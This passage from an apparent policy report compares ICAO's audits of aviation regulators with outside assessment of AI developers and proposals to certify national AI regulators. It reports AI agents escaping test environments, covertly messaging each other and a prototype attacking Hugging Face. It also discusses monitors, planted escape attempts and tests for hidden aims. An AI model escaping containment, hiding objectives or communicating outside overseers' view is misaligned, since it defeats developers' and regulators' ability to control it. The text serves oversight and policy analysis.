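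Six states have never had an audit: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. ICAO has audited Afghanistan and Iraq only from documents. Several of these countries have been at war, and the rest have very little air traffic. *Monitoring Safety* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that 13 states were still waiting for an audit at the end of 2010. Even then, airlines from the audited states accounted for 99% of the world's air traffic. So the missing audits affect few passengers, but the unaudited states include some of the places where oversight is likely to be weakest.

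States can also delay audits. Ten audits and other visits were postponed at the host's request between 2022 and 2024, which ICAO describes as a significant increase. The Assembly urges members to accept visits as planned unless they have compelling reasons not to. ICAO cannot force a state to admit its auditors, so "mandatory" means that the state has agreed to an audit and will attract attention if it refuses.

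### Whether better scores mean safer flying

ICAO has said for years that its score tracks safety. Its first annual safety report, as summarised by Werfelman, found that effective implementation correlates with accident rates. Independent research supports this. Spence (2013), *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, found that states complying more fully with ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), *International standardization compliance in aviation*, also found a relationship between compliance and deaths, though fatality rates were also associated with a state's GDP and population.

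This is decent evidence that the score measures something real, but it doesn't show that raising the score makes flying safer. A government that runs its aviation authority well probably also runs good airports, trains good air traffic controllers and has courts that enforce contracts, and any of these could be what makes flying safer. Adjusting for wealth helps, but a country's wealth is not a reliable guide to how well it is governed.

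Accidents are also too rare to test the score country by country. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, or about 0.11 for every million departures, according to ICAO. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident in about 91 years. Suppose its flights are ten times as dangerous as the average. It would still have a good chance of getting through a decade without a fatal accident:

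e<sup>−1.1</sup> ≈ 0.33, or one in three.

At the worse 2024 rate, the chance is about 7%. A government could easily mistake ten quiet years for good oversight, which is a major reason to audit the oversight directly. But because accidents are rare, it is also hard to prove that the auditors are asking the right questions.

Worldwide figures are not much steadier. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single Air India crash killed 260 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation noted. According to ICAO (2025), the overall accident rate, which includes non-fatal accidents, rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. It then fell to about 2.2 in 2025. The average EI barely changed over this period. Oversight may still have an effect, but it doesn't show up in year-to-year changes.

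Flying has become much safer since the audits began. An ICAO chart compares the actual number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with the number there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low while traffic grew. The gap between the two becomes large after 1999. ICAO credits better technology and other measures along with its programme.

Even so, the comparison is too favorable to the audits, because it assumes that safety would otherwise have stopped improving in 1999. If better engines, cockpit warnings and training had already been cutting the accident rate by 3% a year and continued to do so, the rate would have fallen by more than half in 25 years without any audits. A fairer test would compare the actual rate with the earlier trend. A better one would compare states that ICAO audited early with similar states that it audited late, though the two groups would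 still have differed in ways that affect safety.

The audits very likely help somewhat. They identify faults that plausibly cause accidents, and states correct many of these faults. Nobody knows how many lives this has saved.

### A good score and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long been one of the world's most respected regulators, and the United States has scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits. The FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

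In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false sensor readings, and the pilots had struggled to counter it. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older ones, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials responsible did not fully understand the change. Boeing employees did much of the detailed approval work on the FAA's behalf, as American law allows.

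An ICAO audit would probably not have caught this. Auditors can confirm that a state has qualified engineers, a documented procedure for approving designs and a system for supervising the people to whom it delegates work. The FAA had all of these, but it failed in how particular people used them on one project, under commercial pressure from a manufacturer racing to match a rival's new aircraft. An auditor with a couple of weeks and hundreds of questions to get through will rarely reach that level of detail.

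Dishonesty also played a part. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. A regulator that is competent on every measure can still approve a dangerous design if the manufacturer misleads it. This doesn't entirely excuse the FAA, because a better regulator would have asked harder questions.

The FAA's response between the two crashes is more damaging. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told airlines to remind their pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. Resolution of safety issues is the weakest element of oversight worldwide, and in this case one of the strongest regulators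 also failed at it.

The failure spread because so few countries design airliners. Most regulators accept the approval of the country where an aircraft was designed, and ICAO's questions about aircraft design don't apply to them. Other countries can ban a bad airline that a weak regulator has certified, but the flawed design the FAA approved was soon flying for dozens of airlines around the world. Indonesia had only just left Europe's list of banned countries when 189 people died there on a Lion Air aircraft of that design, although Indonesian investigators also found faults in the airline's maintenance.

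Other countries lost some of their trust in the FAA as a result. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, the European Union did so a day later, and the FAA a day after that. European and Canadian regulators did their own tests before letting the aircraft fly again, instead of relying on American ones.

The FAA's high score still had value despite the two crashes. Flying within the United States remained extremely safe throughout, and a passenger choosing between regulators would still have done well to choose the FAA. But the score reflected how the FAA handled thousands of routine tasks, and it was much less informative about an unusual project in which a powerful company wanted a quick answer about something new.

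### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

Another way to test capability scores is against a disaster that struck nearly every country at once. In October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 did so, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the research arm of The Economist's publisher. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain came second with 77.9, and the average was about 40.

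Both countries later had some of the highest death rates in the rich world. New Zealand had scored 54 and Vietnam about 49, and both kept deaths extremely low through 2020. Abbey and colleagues compared the index with that year's results in OECD countries, most of them rich, and concluded that it had not predicted how well they coped. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between pandemic-preparedness scores and infection rates, which were better predicted by people's trust in their government and in each other.

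Defenders of the index have several replies, the strongest being that some countries count their cases and deaths more completely than others. The index awards points for good laboratories, and a country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and deaths. It can therefore look worse than a country that misses most of them, just as a developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that doesn't. High-scoring countries also tend to have more old people, for whom COVID-19 was far deadlier.

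Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in 2023. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period, and adjusted for each country's age structure. On this measure, countries with higher scores did better on average, though the United States still did much worse than its score implied. Some of the researchers had helped produce the index, so they had a stake in the result, but their corrections are reasonable and critics of the index had often left them out.

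Another reply is that the index measured what countries could do, and some governments failed to do it. American scientists were able to develop a test for the virus, but the first official test kits were faulty and politicians argued for months about masks. The index had also given the United States very poor marks for access to health care and public confidence in government. The overall score hid both weaknesses, much as an overall EI can hide a lack of inspections.

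This reply is fair to the index's compilers, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted to use the index. A neighbouring country worried about infection crossing the border cares what a government will do. If leadership and public trust decide the outcome, a score that mostly leaves out both will reassure people about the wrong countries.

ICAO's audits have some advantages over the health index. ICAO's auditors visit the country and ask to see the inspection records, whereas the index relies on published documents. Aviation regulators also deal with small faults every day, so an auditor can watch how they respond, and investigators have learned from a century of crashes what needs checking. The index's designers had few modern pandemics to learn from, so they had to guess which capabilities would matter. For now, anyone scoring a state's oversight of AI would also have to guess.

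## What an outside assessor can check at an AI developer

Assessors of AI developers have no agreed standards like ICAO's for aviation, and no comparable record of accidents to learn from. Still, many signs of competence don't depend on unsettled science. For example, an outsider can check who has the authority to stop a training run, or whether the company has fixed a fault it already knew about.

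### What competence would look like

A competent developer has safety staff who understand its models and can stop work without the agreement of the people who want to release them. OpenAI now has a control that stops research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, and in September it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. An assessor would ask who may give the order, and what happened to the last person who gave it unnecessarily. If only a vice-president may give it, the time it takes to reach her adds to the 35 seconds.

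A competent developer also lists hazards before they cause trouble. The dates of the entries matter because anyone can name a hazard after an accident. At OpenAI, an assessor would look for an entry from before May 2026 noting that agents meant to work alone might find a way to communicate with each other. If most of a developer's incidents come from hazards missing from its list, the developer doesn't understand its systems well, however long the list is.

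A test for hidden aims is worth little until someone has shown that it can find them, which they can do by deliberately training a model to have one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

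Assessors can test monitors with planted escape attempts, but they need many of them. A monitor that catches only 86% of attempts would still catch 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of attempts, a developer must show that it caught 59 in a row, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.05. Even then, real attempts may be harder to spot than planted ones.

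An assessor should also check test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continually try to reach the internet from its research systems, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. The assessor should ask for all the results, including the successful escapes, and make a few attempts of her own, both on the developer's systems and on contractors' machines.

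Fixing faults on time is the weakest part of aviation oversight worldwide, and AI developers have no obvious reason to be better at it. They also get less outside help. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Finally, an assessor can compare a developer's past predictions with what happened. Suppose a developer predicts two unauthorised internet connections in the coming year and then records nine. If the true rate were two a year and the connections were independent, the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 4,000, so the developer has clearly misjudged its safeguards. An assessor can't check ratings such as "low" this way, because almost any outcome is consistent with them.

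Three audit questions in ICAO's style might look like this:

| Question | Evidence required | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the staff on duty stop any training run or test without asking a manager? | The written rule, the duty rota, a record of every stop in the past year, and an unannounced drill that the assessor watches | The rule says yes, but nobody has ever used it. In the drill, the engineer rings a director, who calls back 50 minutes later. |
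| Does the monitor catch at least 95% of planted escape attempts? | At least 59 attempts designed by people outside the monitoring team, with every miss reported | The team caught 20 out of 20, but it had copied all 20 from the examples it used to build the monitor. |
| Has the developer fixed every serious fault by the deadline it first set? | The fault log with its original dates, and a repeat test of each repair | The log shows every fault as closed. For six of them, the repair was an email asking staff to be careful. |

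### What outsiders could check in late 2026

No assessor could yet demand answers to a full list of such questions. These were the main arrangements at the end of November 2026:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Access | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of four companies' risks, early 2026 | METR | Their most capable internal models, and non-public information | METR's own judgement | A public report |
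| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Agreed models, data and staff | Questions agreed with OpenAI | Public reports |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluator | Faculty, part of Accenture | Like an employee's, with details unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | OpenAI itself | Full | Its own guidelines | The run should not continue without one |
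| AI Safety Index | Experts chosen by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Public documents and survey answers | The institute's indicators | A published grade |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if necessary | Legal duties for the most capable models | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Unspecified | Unspecified | None |

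METR's review came closest to a common audit because it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and looked at each company as a whole. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies let METR read their models' raw reasoning and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. They also approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work.

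Embedded evaluators would go further by working inside the company. Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Amodei promised to give outsiders access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

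On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for its pilot. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role seems closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

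These assessors will see far more than outsiders usually do, including source code, training data and unfinished models, but they won't have an employee's access. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a copy of an NPR story). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

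The limit on conversations is probably the most damaging. On-call staff traced the agents' message board in June, and an assessor who had met only approved researchers might never have heard of it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

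Anthropic had published fewer details. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would provide their own funding, and METR is investigating Anthropic's summer incidents.

OpenAI's other main proposal concerns safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Hazardous industries have used them for decades. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents: tamper-proof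 records of what agents did, a limit on how often models may recognise that they are in a test, and alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines don't cover how models are used after training. They are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and decides whether it has met them.

Published scorecards don't require a company's permission, so they can cover companies that would never admit an assessor. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. DeepSeek received an F, which partly reflects how little it publishes. The graders also rely on what companies tell them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that outside testers received early and final versions of its o3 model, which shows that testing took place but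 not how good it was.

### What the law adds

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or send experts to do it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mostly apply to models placed on the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers the models it has released, but those it uses internally only in some cases. The rules may therefore not cover a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

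As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given the developer of a certified model some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers an incentive to accept inspection, but it would also tempt them to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors.

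A third type of measure, such as Illinois's SB 315, writes outside audits of the developers themselves into law. How much such an audit achieves depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can easily comply.

The White House accord is weaker than any of these. It is one page long and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, does not specify how the reviews should work. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI presents its embedded assessments partly as a way to keep its commitments under the accord.

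Courts can also act after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation is unproven, but a prosecutor, unlike an embedded assessor, can compel a company to produce documents and witnesses.

### A tidy process for a tiny risk

Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-million chance that one of its models has dangerous hidden aims, and records the estimate with its reasons. Its policy is to spend effort in proportion to risk, so it assigns forty people to data leaks and one engineer to hidden aims. The engineer reviews the question every quarter and files a note on time.

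An assessor may check whether a developer has a list of hazards, a rating for each, a named person in charge and a record of reviews. A developer with all of these can get an excellent score even if nobody there has ever tested a model for hidden aims.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This works well only if the claims are ambitious, like one of the claims in OpenAI's pilot, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. A developer less worried about misalignment could claim only that its models follow instructions in 99% of customers' chats, and an assessor would truthfully confirm it.

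Safety cases have the same weakness, because someone has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had fatally undermined the safety case. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not looked closely enough to object. A stricter auditor would have noticed the open hazards, but would have had more trouble finding fault with a complete, well-written document that rated the fire as improbable.

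The usual reply is to specify the hazards in advance and require every developer to guard against them, however unlikely it thinks they are. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor to have emergency cooling that can cope with a complete break in the largest pipe of its cooling system, even if the operator argues that such pipes don't break.

For AI, the reply works best if one splits the risk in two:

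P(catastrophe) = P(a model tries to escape control) × P(the safeguards fail, if it tries).

Rivals disagree mostly about how likely a model is to be misaligned. An assessor can test, at least roughly, how likely the safeguards are to fail if it is, by having people or models attack them. Suppose one developer puts the chance of misalignment at 0.1% and another puts it at 30%. They can still agree that the safeguards failed in 5 attacks out of 100. A standard could require every developer to get that failure rate below 1% without requiring anyone to reveal or defend an estimate of misalignment.

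The objection is that choosing the hazards and the 1% failure rate reopens the original dispute. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% lowers the overall risk by 1.2 percentage points by the worried developer's estimate, but by only 0.004 points by the optimistic developer's, so the optimist will object to the cost. The optimist may also dispute the choice of attacks, since safeguards that stop today's models may not stop a much more capable one.

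The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, whatever it believes about them. But each company sets and justifies its own level of acceptable risk, so a low estimate of the risk can still influence its decision at that stage. Meta refused to sign the code even with this latitude.

The nuclear precedent suggests that the objection is partly right. The American regulator spent more than a decade considering whether to relax the rule about the largest pipe, on the grounds that a complete break was so unlikely, and dropped the idea in 2016. Reactors kept their emergency cooling throughout, so inspectors could still check it during the dispute. But a break in the largest pipe turned out to be the wrong hazard to concentrate on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a minor fault and a valve that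 stuck open, and the operators made it worse by turning down the emergency cooling.

Rivals could avoid some of the dispute by starting with what has already happened. After 2026, no developer can plausibly dismiss as science fiction the idea that agents might escape a test environment or communicate when they shouldn't. Rivals could agree to add any failure seen at one developer to everyone's list of hazards without agreeing on probabilities. The list would still omit the case that worries pessimists most, a model that passes every test and waits for a better opportunity to misbehave. Researchers have produced weaker versions of this behavior in experiments, but an optimist may reasonably say that an experiment designed to produce it proves little. Rivals would still have to bargain over whether to include hazards of this kind.

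### When the tests are weak

Even a developer that accepts the full list may lack a reliable test for hidden aims. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the settings where the model was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

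Assessors also depend on AI to read the evidence. Three people could hardly have read everything about the Hugging Face incident themselves in six days. But Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated it, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

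It is best for an assessor to rely less on tests of what a model wants. The assessor can instead assume the model is hostile and check whether the sandbox, monitors and stop control would contain it. OpenAI says it already relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Such tests help for now, but the assessor has to attack these safeguards about as cleverly as the model would, which will become harder.

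### Secrets and fees

An assessor often needs the information that a company most wants to hide. For example, how a developer rewards its models during training is a trade secret, but it's also the most likely explanation for a hidden aim. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It now lets evaluators it knows decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

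Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a reasonable compromise. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where the gaps are. A rival government will be less reassured, because it has to trust both Apollo's judgement and OpenAI's reasons for each gap.

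Payment may matter as much as access. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators opposing other significant business ties of this kind. Non-profits can also face pressure, because a company that dislikes their findings can decline to invite them back.

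There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report accurately. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution.

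AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with someone else assigning the assessors. This would probably be harder than in Gujarat, which had plenty of auditors, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine American audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive and the possible harm to outsiders was severe, as in aviation. They recommend that governments take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models and leave routine audits of company procedures to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that this could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

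### Audits that go out of date

Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and a developer can release a new model in less time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but it makes the published findings even older.

An assessment of the company goes out of date more slowly than an assessment of a model, because a duty rota or a fault log doesn't change with every release. It doesn't help when a new training method produces a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before. For those cases, an assessor needs the right to return whenever the developer makes a specified change, such as giving agents access to a new system or letting them run for days without supervision. The assessor would rely on the developer to report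 these changes, so it would also have to check periodically for unreported ones.

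## Certifying countries' oversight of their AI developers

Few developers would give assessors from a rival country the access that OpenAI has given Apollo Research. Governments could instead audit one another's regulators, as ICAO does in aviation, and leave each regulator to inspect the developers in its own country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version of this idea, called jurisdictional certification.

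### A certificate for the government, not the company

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would work with regulators and companies to write minimum standards, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. It would certify the states that passed, but not companies or models. Members would impose penalties through their own trade laws. They would bar imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips and other inputs for building AI.

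In one version of the standards, a state would have to license every model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, every company that trains such models, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies, so a developer couldn't easily train a forbidden model on rented machines. The calculation threshold would need regular revision. EU law already uses one ten times as high to identify the riskiest general-purpose models.

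Trade penalties often fail because they also hurt the country that imposes them, and each member would rather leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, so it would have more to lose by doing nothing than by enforcing the restrictions. They admit that the arrangement could collapse if a large market left. If the United States gave up its certificate, the other members would have to stop buying American AI or give up their own certificates, and many would probably give up their certificates.

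Taken literally, the import ban also covers far too much. Suppose a phone contains parts from 200 suppliers, each with a 5% chance of having used an uncertified model somewhere in its design work. The chance that none of them did is 0.95<sup>200</sup>, or roughly 1 in 28,500. Customs officers would also have no way of knowing whether a supplier had used such a model, especially if anyone can download it. A ban on selling access to uncertified models would be much easier to enforce.

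The main attraction of certifying governments is secrecy, because domestic regulators would see the developers' training methods while the IAIO would see only how the regulators work. States that can't afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect their companies. Hans Blix, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared outside inspection to having the lift company check a lift, since a notice saying that the owner had inspected it would be less credible.

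### What it takes from aviation, shipping and banking

The proposal borrows two features from ICAO, the audit of governments and the reliance on other states to act on the results. China, for example, recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments' supervision of shipping and, like ICAO, has no power to punish. But ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails to meet IMO standards, and a ship that has called at a non-compliant port may face costly inspections at the next one. Many owners, however, register their vessels in whichever country has the least demanding rules. An American developer could similarly train its models in a data centre abroad, which is a good reason to license data centres as well as companies.

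The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that fights money laundering, offers a way to test results. Its assessors check whether a state has the right laws and whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes. FATF puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. By FATF's count, 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but it found that many of them still struggled to take effective action.

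FATF's lists also put more pressure on small countries than on large ones with similar faults. In 2016, its assessors gave the United States a failing mark for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but FATF did not grey-list it.

### Other proposals, and a dispute over chips

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a similar body, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, and also compare it with ICAO and FATF. It would set standards, help states apply them, and might monitor their compliance. They are more cautious about monitoring because they expect it to be very difficult to do adequately across major geopolitical divides, though they think the powers might share an interest in safety. They also worry about how to get states to join and about standards falling behind the technology.

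*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each state's regulation of its AI developers. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

Chinese institutions and companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, contributed to a different proposal, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It gives the United Nations the central role and criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking that leaves countries less able and willing to cooperate. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its foreign ministry repeated in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*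 (2026).

The two camps could probably agree on much of what a competent regulator does. They disagree about penalties, because restricting access to chips would be the main way to enforce certification, and China would face the restrictions first.

### Eight questions for a government

ICAO's eight critical elements translate fairly easily into questions for a state that hosts AI developers.

| Critical element | What an auditor would ask | Evidence |
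|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Can officials enter a developer's premises and stop a training run, even for a model it never plans to release? | The law, and any court ruling on it |
| 2. Regulations | Do the rules say what a developer must test, monitor and report during training? | The rules, with dates of revision |
| 3. Organisation | Is one authority responsible, and does it answer to someone other than the ministry that promotes AI? | Its budget and chain of command |
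| 4. Qualified staff | How many inspectors can test a model themselves, and how many left for developers last year? | Staff records and a practical exercise |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Do inspectors have written procedures, secure rooms and enough computing power? | A visit to the inspectors' offices |
| 6. Licensing | Does the authority check a developer before it trains a very capable model, and has it ever refused? | Applications and decisions |
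| 7. Surveillance | How often do inspectors arrive unannounced, and do they also visit contractors? | Inspection reports |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | What did the authority order after the last serious incident, and did it check the repair? | Orders, deadlines and repeat tests |

Public information is enough for a rough trial assessment of three of these elements. The table below is only an illustration, since a real auditor would read inspection reports and interview staff.

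| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | No general federal law on the safety of the most capable models. Some states, such as California, have their own. | Binding rules on AI services for the public. The national AI safety framework is guidance. | Legal duties for developers of the most capable models, with fines. |
| Surveillance | Outside assessors enter by agreement with the company. | Officials assess many services before launch, largely for the content they produce. | The Commission has had the power to evaluate models only since August 2026. |
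| Resolution of safety issues | After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose its own pauses and repairs. California sued four months later. | Regulators can suspend a service. How they would handle an escaped agent is unclear. | The Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but perhaps not for one used only inside a company. |

The EU would probably get the best mark for legislation, but it hosts few of the leading developers. The United States and China, which host nearly all of them, would do worse. The United States relies heavily on its companies' goodwill. China has more power over its developers but, as far as outsiders can tell, uses it mostly to control the output of public chatbots.

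All three would lose marks for their oversight of models that developers use only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. China's rules on generative AI don't cover systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. California requires large developers to submit to the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which provides less oversight than an inspection would.

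An auditor would also have to decide whether to give the US government credit for restricting two of Anthropic's models in June. The restrictions show that officials can restrain a developer, but not that they can recognise a dangerous training run.

### Where AI differs from aviation

AI lacks the agreed standards that ICAO's auditors can hold a state to. This is a limited obstacle, because most of the eight questions concern the regulator's powers, staff and records. But an auditor who finds that inspectors visit every month won't know whether they look for the right things.

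Aviation also has more failures to learn from. Airlines had about 84 accidents in 2025, few of them fatal, and investigators could learn something from each. The World Internet Conference counts about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but over 60% of them concerned digital security and robustness, privacy and human rights, or transparency. The break-ins of 2026 are far more useful to learn from, but there are only a few of them.

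The hardest difference to overcome is that aviation regulators get their leverage from access to one another's countries. If a state with 1% of the world market for AI loses its certificate and every other state shuts it out, it loses 99% of its possible customers. But suppose the United States and China have 40% each. If either loses its certificate, it keeps its home market, and it may never have expected to sell much to the other. The certificate then protects access to only the remaining 20%. Those sales are still worth a lot of money, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power might give them up.

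This concentration also means that a certification scheme without the United States or China would mostly certify countries that don't build the most dangerous systems. Aircraft design is a closer parallel to AI than airline safety is, because a few countries approve the designs that everyone else flies. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that ICAO's audits are weakest on design approval.

The governments concerned also want their developers to win. "We must stay ahead," the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in November, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) Aviation had a milder form of this conflict, because nobody thought the country with the best airline would dominate the others. American law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as keep it safe until 1996,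 when Congress changed the agency's mandate after a fatal crash in Florida.

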